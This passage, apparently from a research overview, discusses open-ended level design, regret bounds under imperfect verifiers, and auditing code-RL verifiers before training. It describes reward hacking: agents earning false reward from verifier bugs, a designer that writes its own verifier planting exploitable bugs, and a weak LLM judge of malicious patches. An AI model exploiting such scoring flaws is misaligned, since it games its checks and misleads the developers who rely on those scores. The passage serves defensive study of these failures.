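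Sheth and colleagues consider the objection that open-ended methods can make AI systems more robust by finding their weaknesses. They agree that this benefit is important, but reply that the same methods can produce failures outside the range anyone has tested.

### Would a more capable designer help?

A more capable designer should be better at finding levels that expose a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a guarantee that limits an agent's regret to ε + η, where η is the designer's shortfall. A better designer reduces η.

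But the guarantee applies to the score that the designer sees. If that score can differ from the true return by up to *b*, the best score and the agent's own score can each be wrong by that amount, so

worst-case true regret ≤ ε + η + 2*b*.

With ε = 0.02 and *b* = 0.05, improving the designer from η = 0.3 to η = 0.01 lowers the bound from 0.42 to 0.13. If even one verifier gives full marks to worthless work, *b* is 1 and the bound rules out no outcome, however good the designer is.

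A capable designer could make the scoring worse. When the designer writes both the task and the verifier, as in SPADE, it can raise measured regret by writing a bug that the agent has not yet found. This can happen without any intent, because training reinforces whatever earned a high reward before. Keeping the scoring code outside the designer's control would prevent this, though the designer could still search for levels on which the existing code fails.

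The same ability becomes useful if people inspect the levels before the agent trains on them. In the earlier example, 10% of the designer's buffer was faulty, compared with 0.1% of all generated levels. A person who checked 100 levels from the buffer would find about ten faults, but would most likely find none in 100 random levels. They could then correct the rewards and run the search again.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* similarly recommends that developers search verifiers for faults before training and compare strict and permissive versions. Zhang's experiment shows that even a small check can help. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of false reward each task later produced during training.

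Such checks still need a reliable way to recognise a fault. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a test in which a language-model judge detected malicious software patches with only 55.4% accuracy. Running a suspected exploit gives stronger evidence than asking a model to judge it, but someone has to decide what the task was meant to require.

That decision is hardest on levels that the reward's designer never imagined. According to *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), developers usually write a reward that works in a few environments, then discover in later testing another where it leads to bad behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that an agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and act cautiously elsewhere.

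In the maze, a reward written when the cheese was always in the corner would be evidence for both "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner". A designer could look for levels where these two readings call for different behaviour and show them to a person before training. This would work without knowing which reading was correct, as long as the designer's candidates included both.
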